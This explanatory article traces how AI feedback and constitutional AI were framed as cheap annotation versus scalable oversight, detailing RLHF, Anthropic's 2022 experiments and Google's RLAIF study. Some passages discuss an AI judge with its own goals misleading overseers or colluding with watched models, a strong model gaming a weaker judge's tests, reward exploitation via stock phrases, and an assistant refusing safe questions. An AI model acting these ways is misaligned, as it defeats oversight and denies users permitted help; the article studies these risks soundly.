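# How academic research recast AI feedback as cheap annotation rather than scalable oversight

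## What AI feedback is, and two meanings of scalable oversight

In AI feedback, one language model judges the outputs that developers use to train another. The judging model picks the better of two answers, or grades a single one, in place of a paid human rater. Anthropic, an AI developer, introduced the practice at scale in 2022 with constitutional AI, which uses a short written list of principles to guide the model's judgements.

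Researchers have since described AI feedback in two ways. In the annotation framing, it is a cheaper substitute for human labels, and a good AI judge is one whose judgments match people's. In the oversight framing, it is a way to supervise models whose work people cannot judge well enough on their own. Both framings grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older training method, and scalable oversight, a research problem whose name has had two meanings.

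### RLHF in three steps

RLHF trains a model toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as writing a good poem or refusing a request tactfully. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy, which is the usual name for the model being trained. The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), counts preparing that model as a separate step and combines collecting feedback with fitting the reward model, so descriptions of the "three steps" do not always match.

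In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two models each write one, and the audience has to say which is better. If a rater picks poem A, the record of that choice, together with the prompt and the two poems, is a preference label. The first step is to collect many such labels, typically tens of thousands.

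In the second step developers train a separate model, the reward model, to give any response a score, so that the responses people preferred score higher. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The standard formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If the reward model gives poem A a score of 2 and poem B a score of 1, it predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to shrink the total penalty over all the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularized the modern form of RLHF, compares the scores to Elo ratings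 in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

The third step needs no human rater. The policy writes new poems, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy optimized hard enough will find responses that score well without being good.

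AI feedback changes the first step. The prompt and the two poems stay the same, but a language model judges which poem is better, and its judgment becomes the preference label. The reward model and the reinforcement learning follow as before. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes its reinforcement learning stage as RLHF with a language model supplying the labels about harmlessness. People still supplied the labels about helpfulness.

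RLAIF is a smaller change than it may sound. Bai and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF had already partly automated supervision, since the score that trains the policy comes from a model rather than from a person looking at the output. With RLAIF, people no longer choose between the poems, but they still write the instructions the judge uses to choose.

### Oversight on a limited budget

Later papers usually trace the phrase "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper classifies scalable oversight as a problem in which the designer knows the objective, or can at least check it, but checking it often would take too many resources.

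Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. It should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside cellphones. Asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything would settle most doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask about every object. The designer wants to maximise how pleased the user would be after inspecting the result closely for several hours. Nobody has several hours for each training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in, or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass these checks without achieving the real goal, for example by sweeping the mess under the rug, where a long inspection would find it.

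Amodei and colleagues suggest combining rare evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. They frame this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but is judged on all of them. They propose revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task to see whether the agent learns nearly as fast as with full information. They also suggest training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions wherever the real reward is missing, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

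Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the 2017 paper on human preferences. A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and in the later paper Christiano and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person reward all of it. Instead, they asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, which took three to five seconds per comparison. The agent learned most of the tasks from feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

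"Cheap" was part of the original definition of scalable oversight, and RLHF was itself a way to save human labour, so the annotation and oversight framings overlap from the start. A researcher who values AI feedback because it makes labels cheaper is working on part of the problem Amodei and colleagues posed.

Their version does make one generous assumption. The user who inspects the office for several hours gets the answer right.

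### Oversight of systems that may outperform people

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) drops that assumption. It defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The aim is supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human level, even when a model knows things its supervisors do not or acts to mislead them. The paper also takes up a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for studying the problem early, in which non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at a task and experts check the result at the end.

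The two meanings differ in whether more time would help. The user can judge the office given a free afternoon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, gives the harder case of a person trying to judge how good a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, is. Even a week may not be enough for that. There is some evidence that the difference also exists for language models. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study of model-written summaries in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

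The boundary between difficulty and cost is still blurred, because work that is hard to check can also be expensive to check. Shah and colleagues also describe an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers could eventually check one, but paying for their hours would make a single label very expensive. The proposed remedy is a second AI that points to a few suspect lines for a person to read.

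Later papers treat the two meanings differently. Casper and colleagues keep the budget sense, defining scalable oversight as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth, but also discuss superhuman models under that heading. They class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, and people's inability to evaluate very hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF. In *AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey led from Peking University, Ji, Qiu and colleagues name both sources of the problem: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour, such as summarising a book or writing complex code, is too complicated to evaluate easily.

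Other papers leave the budget out of the definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes its definition from Bowman and colleagues, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field as designing protocols that let a weaker system supervise a stronger one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both credit the capability sense to the 2016 paper. Bowman and colleagues had done the same in their introduction, though two of them, Amodei and Christopher Olah, had helped write the 2016 paper. In print, the field began with cheap labels and turned to superhuman systems later, but a reader who meets the term through these papers could easily conclude the opposite.

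The budget sense has also returned in a new form. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions and argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues discuss people reviewing research code, not labels for training, but their argument is a reason not to treat the budget problem as the less serious one.

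### Google DeepMind's division between amplified oversight and AI judges

Shah and colleagues give the two problems separate names, calling the hard one "amplified oversight". Its goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. The main idea is to use AI systems to bring those reasons to light, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, treat "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" as names for the same line of research, which they distinguish from letting AI raters work alone. They favour combining human and AI raters, for example by giving a human rater an AI assistant or by sending each item to whichever kind of rater is more likely to get it right.

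Feedback of that quality will be expensive, so Shah and colleagues then ask how to stretch a fixed supervision budget made up of raters' pay, computing power and the limited supply of good raters. Developers can train a reward model to approximate the expensive feedback, or they can prompt a language model for a verdict, as in the report's example of constitutional AI. The report also proposes AI judges that are cheaper than the policy they oversee and typically weaker. These judges can review far more cases than people can, but less accurately, so they have to detect when their verdicts may be wrong and pass those cases to a better source of judgement. Shah and colleagues distinguish them from amplified oversight on this basis, since a cheap judge may pass on a case but amplified oversight has to produce a reliable verdict by itself.

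This follows the 2016 scheme, with a language model as the frequently used proxy and amplified oversight as the rarely used evaluation of the true objective. The division is useful, but AI feedback does not fit neatly on either side. The same report presents constitutional AI as a cheap approximation and also lists it among the methods of amplified oversight, next to work on AI-written critiques that help human raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also counts it as a mechanism of amplified oversight. The details of a study's set-up are therefore a better guide to which problem it addresses than the name of its method.

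### Three questions for each case

**Is the judge stronger or weaker than the policy?** When a large commercial model labels data for a small one, the feedback transfers ability that the large model already has. This is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can work very well, but it doesn't show whether supervision would work if the judge were weaker than the policy, which is the case that concerned Bowman and colleagues. In a middle case, the judge is the policy itself or a closely related model. Bai and colleagues hope that AI supervision could extend to powerful systems, provided that the supervisor's ability keeps pace with that of the system it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with what people intend.

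**What do developers tell the judge to look for?** A preference label records only which answer won. The criteria for choosing it are in the judge's instructions. Contractors in the 2017 experiments worked from a description of one or two sentences. Casper and colleagues call the choice of such instructions a further layer of arbitrariness, and in 2023 they knew of no public research on its effects. An AI judge gets its instructions in a prompt, so a researcher can change a line and label everything again. For the goldfish poems, asking "which would most readers prefer?" makes the judge predict human taste, while asking "which avoids stock rhymes?" makes it apply a rule that many readers would not apply. Constitutional AI uses the second kind of instruction, partly so that outsiders can read what the model is being trained toward, which they could not do from tens of thousands of separate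 labels.

**Does success mean agreeing with people or being right where they err?** The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which the AI judge picks the same response as a human. This measure can rank a more accurate judge below a less accurate one. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, each with a correct answer, and human raters get 80 right. A judge that copies all their choices, including the errors, has an agreement rate of 100%, while a judge that gets all 100 right has a rate of only 80%.

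How much this matters depends on the task. The quality of a goldfish poem depends only on what readers like, and Lambert describes preference training today as largely about style, with a separate kind of reinforcement learning for problems that a program can check. Agreement is a reasonable standard for style but a weaker one for the contract or the Go move. Even a sound label may be little evidence that an answer is correct, because, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

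The true objective in the 2016 definition is a person's verdict after hours of inspection. A rater who spends a few seconds on each pair is already a quick proxy for that verdict, so measuring AI feedback by its agreement with such raters compares one proxy with another.

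## Constitutional AI in 2022: what Anthropic claimed and what it tested

Anthropic already had an assistant trained with ordinary RLHF when it published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had described that assistant in April. It often refused questions it could safely have answered. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving such replies for the rest of the conversation.

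Anthropic traced the evasiveness to its crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which the reward model then learned to reward too. Anthropic had also largely let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When its researchers labelled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. For constitutional AI, Anthropic replaced the human labels about harm with labels from a language model.

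### Four motives and two conditions

Bai and colleagues list four motives. They wanted to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, which they call scaling supervision. They also wanted an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the question, and they wanted people to be able to read the principles that govern the model. Finally, they wanted to experiment faster, since changing the objective no longer requires new human labels when an AI is the judge.

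"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives two reasons for scaling supervision. The first is that AI supervision may cost less than human feedback and lets people concentrate on a small amount of careful oversight. The second is that AI systems already perform some tasks at or above human level, so developers need ways to oversee them. The paper says AI supervision might be one such way if the supervisor's capability "can scale proportionally with the capabilities of the actor" (the model under supervision) and if the supervisor "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints". The paper italicizes the "if", and both conditions are demanding. A supervisor that falls behind the actor will miss the actor's mistakes, and a supervisor with the wrong goals will pass them on to every model it helps to train.

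Bai and colleagues designed a deliberately extreme experiment. They reduced human input about harm to a short list of principles and a few worked examples, to test whether that would be enough. Their long-term aim was to make human supervision more effective, and they said explicitly that they did not want to remove it.

### Stage one: critique and revision

The method starts from an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on helpfulness alone, so it follows instructions, including harmful ones. In the paper's example a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. (The app is fictitious.)

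The researchers then add a pre-written instruction to identify ways in which this response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique saying that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers next add an instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The model's revision strongly advises against the hack and mentions possible legal trouble. Finally, the researchers attach the revision to the original question and remove everything in between. The result looks like an ordinary conversation in which a user asks for a hack and the assistant declines and explains why.

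The revised answer can be critiqued and revised again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Each principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many principles address harm in general, while others address narrower concerns such as gender bias, crime or content unsuitable for children. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers included examples of both in the prompt.

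Anthropic used 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model generated 140,335. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model, one that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on the revisions. To preserve helpfulness, it mixed in the original assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary human-written requests. This stage mainly prepares for the next one, reinforcement learning, which needs less trial and error if the model already tends to give the right kind of answer.

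### Stage two: the AI judge

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. For the wifi question, suppose answer A explains why the hack is wrong, and answer B does the same but also suggests asking the neighbour for the password. The judge, a separate pretrained model, receives the conversation, the two answers as multiple-choice options, and one principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. Under one such principle, the judge must choose the less harmful response, the one more like what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each option.

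These probabilities are divided by their sum to produce the preference label. If the judge gives "B" a probability of 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A. This is a soft label, whereas a crowdworker's choice produces a hard label of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser.

The difference affects what the reward model learns. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to B, the training penalty for this soft label is

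−0.75 ln(p) − 0.25 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p is 0.75, which means B's score is about 1.1 points above A's. With a hard label, the penalty is −ln(p), which keeps shrinking as B's score rises further above A's, so this one comparison would push the reward model toward an ever larger gap. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 75% probability were right about 75% of the time.

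Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness made by an AI, one for each prompt, and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness made by people, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. Reinforcement learning then worked as in RLHF, with nearly a million additional prompts written by a model.

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge reasons in writing before it answers. The judge was the helpful assistant, which writes better reasoning than a model without assistant training. Its reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. To correct this, the researchers clamped the labels to between 40% and 60%, so that a verdict of 98% counted as 60%. By the arithmetic above, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.4. A looser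 clamp, between 20% and 80%, helped only slightly.

### What crowdworkers preferred

To compare the finished models, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with two of them at a time and chose between their replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models, and converted the results into Elo scores. If one model leads another by d points, the expected share of comparisons that it wins is

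1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means that workers prefer the model about 64% of the time.

At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained with AI labels were less harmful than the RLHF models. Stage one alone produced a model that was less harmful than the purely helpful assistant but more harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either. Chain-of-thought labels seemed to make the final policy slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

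Readers interpreted the chart of these scores differently. Anthropic's policy memo on the method (April 2023) called the result a win-win, saying constitutional training produced models that were both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF did. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids* (2023) that the models were also less helpful at a given level of harmlessness, though he thought the benefit outweighed this loss.

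Anthropic discloses a more serious difficulty with these tests. It told crowdworkers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the thoughtful one to the evasive one. The RLHF model was trained on human labels collected when workers had no such instruction, and those labels probably favoured evasion. The model was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned.

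The results show signs of this. In the crowdworker comparisons, the RLHF model's harmlessness score fell late in training, which Anthropic attributes to growing evasiveness. Anthropic also used a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings to score responses to 64 held-out prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 4. On that scale, which does not penalize evasiveness, the RLHF model became less harmful as training went on.

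The models also differed in other ways. The AI-labelled policies began reinforcement learning from the stage-one model, while the RLHF policies began from a plain pretrained one. The amount of data may have differed too, since the April paper lists about 44,000 human comparisons about harm, roughly a quarter as many as the AI judge produced. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, later pointed out that the 2022 work had not directly compared human with AI feedback. The crowdworker results are good evidence that the whole method works, but much weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones.

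The second motive was to make models less evasive, and the improvement is hard to dispute. Bai and colleagues found their new models "virtually never evasive", and the printed samples support this. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, the RLHF model says that it won't respond, while the new model objects and suggests applying for assistance programs. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the RLHF model says it did not understand, while the new model treats the question as a joke and recommends a diet of fruits and vegetables.

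Fixing the model's evasiveness may not have required an AI judge. While collecting the earlier data, Anthropic had asked workers to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained few examples of a good way to handle a harmful request. The April paper had already proposed having workers mostly choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction. New instructions for human labellers might also have fixed the evasiveness, but would have required another round of labelling. If so, the AI judge's contribution was to make the fix quicker and cheaper.

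### How much the principles and the reasoning reveal

Bai and colleagues printed all 32 of their short principles. This showed what they had told the AI judge, so this part of the transparency motive needed no experiment. They admit that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and they think a wider group of people should write the principles for real systems.

Knowing the instructions does not necessarily let a reader predict how the model will behave. With too much reinforcement learning, the models scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. None of the principles requires that phrase. One of the revision instructions does call for replies like those of a caring friend or therapist, so a reader might have expected kindness, but probably not the same reassurance in most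 answers. The paper treats these behaviours as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good guide once a system optimises for it.

Bai and colleagues also hoped that written reasoning would make the model's decisions easier to follow, but the results were mixed. They found that the critiques in stage one were often inaccurate or overstated. For example, after two revisions, the answer to the grocery-store question already includes a statement that stealing is unethical and illegal, but the third critique is that it fails to mention that theft is illegal. The fourth is that the discussion of legality may be too intense for young children, and the last revision leaves the law out. The user never mentioned children, so that concern presumably came from the principle about age-appropriate content, which the random draw can apply to any conversation.

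The revisions still improved on the original answer, mostly in the first round. When the researchers skipped the critiques and asked for a revision directly, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about equally well. The researchers kept the critiques partly because the critiques might show how the model reasons. But if a large model revises about as well without a critique, the critique may not accurately explain why the revision turned out as it did.

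Clamping weakened the link between reasoning and training in stage two. Even when the chain of thought concluded that one answer was clearly dangerous and the other fine, the label could favor the better answer by no more than 60%, the same limit that applied to a slight difference. This was a reasonable fix for overconfident probabilities, but it meant that even clear written reasoning reached the policy only as a mild preference for one answer.

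### Changing the objective without new labels

Anthropic did get the faster iteration it wanted, although the 2022 paper does not report the hours or dollars saved. When over-trained models became too harsh, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve. They judged the improvement informally, by reading samples. With crowdworkers, the same correction would have required new instructions and a new round of data collection, so the example still demonstrates the main practical advantage of an AI judge. Anthropic used this advantage again in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), training models against stated desires for power and self-preservation without new human labels for those traits.

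Bai and colleagues suggested larger experiments that would label the same responses along dozens of dimensions, such as tone or caution, and study how training on one affects the others. With human labels, each dimension would need its own dataset. They also hoped to update the reward model continually as the policy changed. The RLHF team had done this roughly weekly with fresh human data, and an AI judge could automate the process completely.

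Anthropic also made the cost argument to policymakers. Its policy memo gives three reasons why the method matters: it makes models less harmful, it increases transparency, and it is "a scalable safety measure" because it takes much less time and fewer resources than collecting tens of thousands of human labels. Anthropic adds that crowdworkers no longer have to read offensive outputs, and that lower costs give developers an incentive to adopt the method. Within four months of the paper, Anthropic itself was therefore recommending the method partly as a cheaper source of labels, so the annotation framing did not begin as an outsider's misreading.

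### A judge the same size as the policy

The evidence on supervising more capable systems begins with a test of how well language models judge replies. Anthropic's researchers had previously written 221 conversations, each ending in a better and a worse reply. Language models could now pick the better one well over 90% of the time, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder cases, mostly about subtle harms. On the combined 438 questions, accuracy rose with model size, and chain-of-thought reasoning helped the larger models significantly. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was still slightly less accurate than a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, but the trend suggested that a larger one would match it.

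The rising trend supports the hope that judges improve as models do. But Anthropic's staff wrote the answer key, so the test included only questions they believed people could answer. A second test was even easier for people to answer. It used 254 conversations that both the participating crowdworker and an independent reviewer had rated at the very top or bottom of the harmfulness scale, so the contrast between harmful and ethical behaviour was sharp. These tests can establish that a model recognises harm that people recognise, but not that it would notice harm that people miss.

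The main experiment has the same limit. Every policy in the central comparison of harmlessness and helpfulness had 52 billion parameters. The AI labels that Anthropic checked for calibration also came from a model of that size, and in the printed samples a single 52-billion-parameter assistant wrote the first answer, the critique and the revision. Judge and policy were therefore equal in size in the main runs. Anthropic also trained smaller policies but reported no experiment in which a weaker judge supervised a stronger policy. The design met Anthropic's first condition, that the supervisor keep pace, but did not test what happens when the supervisor falls behind. Crowdworkers then compared the policies, which made sense only because they could tell which one was better.

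The choice of which labels to automate also matters. In an example from the April paper, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other fluently explains the Electoral College but gets the number of electors wrong, an error that is hard to spot. The reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, strongly preferred the fluent reply. Anthropic had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking, and it noticed that they often preferred replies with broken web links.

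An oversight method has to catch errors like these, which affect helpfulness at least as much as harmlessness. Yet constitutional AI kept human labels for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness, which people can often judge at a glance. They can easily see, for example, that advice on hacking a neighbour's wifi is bad. Bai and colleagues expected that helpfulness could also be trained without human feedback, but left that for later work.

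The second condition, that the supervisor stay aligned, was tested even less. The critic in stage one was the same assistant that had just recommended VeryEasyHack, so it could recognise a harm that it had not avoided. Alexander's explanation for the method's success is that a language model has learned a lot about ethics from its training text, but this knowledge has little influence on its behaviour until training connects the two. He compares the method to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients use their reasoning to correct their automatic thoughts.

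He objects that an AI with its own goals to protect would not cooperate. If asked how to make an answer more ethical, it could reply that the answer was already ethical, or change it to serve its goals. He concludes that the method as designed does not go very far toward solving alignment, though it improves control over models without such goals. Separate overseer models might help, but only if they stayed aligned and did not coordinate with the models they watched. The 2022 experiments did not include a judge with any reason to mislead.

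*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) tried to repeat the method on Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and showed that limited ability can be a problem even when a model supervises itself. Training improved the model's harmlessness measures by 40% but lowered its helpfulness by 9%. The model also showed signs of collapse, a deterioration that can occur when a model learns from its own poor outputs. The paper proposes having a more advanced model check the revisions before training, which would probably help but would turn self-supervision into a form of distillation.

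### Anthropic's own assessment in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) placed constitutional AI under scalable oversight. The essay covered both meanings of the term, saying that people may be unable to judge a system's work correctly, or that doing so may take more effort than they can provide at scale. It proposed turning a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision. Anthropic wrote that this idea was "already showing promise" in RLHF and constitutional AI.

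The essay gives a reason to expect AI judges to improve. Language models learn about human values from their training text, much as they learn about other subjects, so larger models should understand those values more accurately. The results on the 438 questions fit this argument, but they do not establish whether such a model would apply what it knows when judging a policy that can find flaws in the model's judgement better than the model can.

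Anthropic saw "room for much more" work to make the techniques reliable with human-level systems, and said a great deal remained to be done to find out whether scaling supervision could succeed at all. It also thought the value of constitutional AI depended on how hard alignment turns out to be. In its most optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF and constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. In a somewhat harder one, developers can make progress by refining them. If alignment is harder still, Anthropic thought success in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might be the best hope.

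The same essay also mentions constitutional AI as a labour-saving tool. In a passage on how AI could speed up AI research, Anthropic says the method reduces "our dependence on human feedback" and lists it alongside coding models that make researchers more productive. In 2023, then, the company described the technique both as a step toward supervising very capable systems and as a way to build them faster.

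Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes a hard case that the 2022 paper had left open. It compares a capable model to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and may learn to give answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are wrong. The over-trained policies in the 2022 paper had a milder, related problem. The reward model scored their stock reassurances too highly, and people noticed because the phrases were obvious. In the hard case, neither the judge nor the people checking it would be able to see the error that the model exploited. The 2022 experiments therefore support using AI supervision to save human effort on judgements that people could make themselves, but leave its use on stronger systems as a hypothesis.

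### Less feedback and less observation

Bai and colleagues also saw a danger in reducing the need for human feedback. Doing so makes it easier to train and deploy a system that people have not thoroughly tested and observed, so developers may release models with failures they did not foresee. They also warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and that a cheaper way to shape a model's behaviour is also available to someone who wants a harmful model. But they saw a benefit to workers, since fewer people would have to provoke a chatbot into saying vile things.

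The warning about observation applies because crowdworkers do more than produce labels. They read the replies they compare and can report a strange or alarming one. Workers on the April project had a Slack channel for reporting problems to Anthropic. An AI judge returns two probabilities, so researchers won't learn about anything else unless they think to ask. In the 2022 study, people still read thousands of replies in the final comparisons, and the researchers caught the boilerplate and the scolding by reading samples. But a developer could use the same training method without that reading. The policy memo accordingly cautions that constitutional AI does not replace robust testing before a system's release.

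## Google's 2023 comparison of AI labels with human labels

*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a trained model gets worse when a developer replaces human preference labels with a model's and changes nothing else. The work was done at Google Research and covered three tasks. Lee and colleagues presented an expanded version, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, with authors from Google DeepMind and Google. The first research question on their slides is "Can RLAIF replace RLHF?" Both versions of the abstract give the same problem to solve, which is that good human labels are expensive to collect. This is a clear example of the annotation framing, and it came from one of the largest AI companies rather than a university with little money for raters.

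### What Anthropic's comparison had left open

Lee and colleagues complain that Anthropic's 2022 paper "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback". Taken literally, this is a little unfair, since Bai and colleagues did have crowdworkers compare policies trained on human harm labels with policies trained on AI harm labels. The training prompts and reinforcement learning settings were the same, but the starting models and the rules on evasive replies also differed.

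The AI and human labels also covered different text. The AI judge compared new pairs of replies from the stage-one model, while the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project and covered replies from earlier models. The human labelers came from Upwork and MTurk, but Surge AI workers did the final tests. Lee and colleagues are therefore right that the 2022 results don't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the labels.

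Google's researchers separated AI labels from the rest of Anthropic's method so they could test the labels alone. In a footnote to the 2023 version, they distinguished RLAIF from "Constitutional AI", which they described as rewriting answers according to written values, and remarked that people sometimes conflate the two. Bai and colleagues had used "Constitutional AI" for both stages of their method. The narrower definition allowed a cleaner experiment but also removed the constitution, since Google's judge worked from ordinary rating instructions.

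### Relabelling the same comparisons

Lee and colleagues started with public datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of responses. They asked a language model to choose between the same responses, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used about 92,000 comparisons collected by OpenAI. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's data from April 2022, with over 40,000 training comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

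The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions without reinforcement learning. The policy and reward models all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model in the same family.

The prompt for comparing summaries began with instructions like those a human rater would get, defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, followed by the post and the two summaries. The judge model first wrote an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt, ran the model again, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". For harmlessness, the best prompt contained two worked examples and asked for the more harmful reply, with no written reasoning. Anthropic's crowdworkers had also made their choices by picking the more harmful reply.

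Language models tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If the model gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. If the model gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, A gets 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5. Averaging cancels the bias in that case, but the resulting label shows no preference between the summaries.

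Google trained the reward model on these soft labels, as Anthropic had. The human labels were hard, so the two reward models differed in the form of their labels as well as the source. This may have helped the reward model trained on AI labels, since Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than hard ones.

On summaries, the two reward models still started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The one for AI labels started from a version already trained to summarize, and the one for human labels from the plain version, because each did slightly better that way. The researchers also saved several versions of each policy during training and chose the final one partly by using a language model to judge which version beat the baseline most often, so an AI judge influenced even the policy trained on human labels. Both problems are much smaller than the confounds in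 the 2022 comparison.

### The agreement rate

To choose the best prompt for the judge, Lee and colleagues used the agreement rate, which they call AI labeler alignment:

agreement = (1/D) × Σ 1[judge's more probable choice on item i = human's choice on item i]

D is the number of comparisons, and the term in square brackets counts as 1 when the choices match and 0 when they do not. Here is an invented case with five comparisons:

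| Comparison | Judge's probability for response 1 | Judge's choice | Human's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The agreement rate is 3/5, or 60%. The near tie in comparison 4 lowers the rate as much as the judge's confident disagreement in comparison 5. The two would affect the reward model very differently, because it is trained on the probabilities.

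With the best prompts, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78.0% of comparisons for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Asking the model to write out its reasoning usually raised agreement, but adding worked examples often did not. With eight examples, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%.

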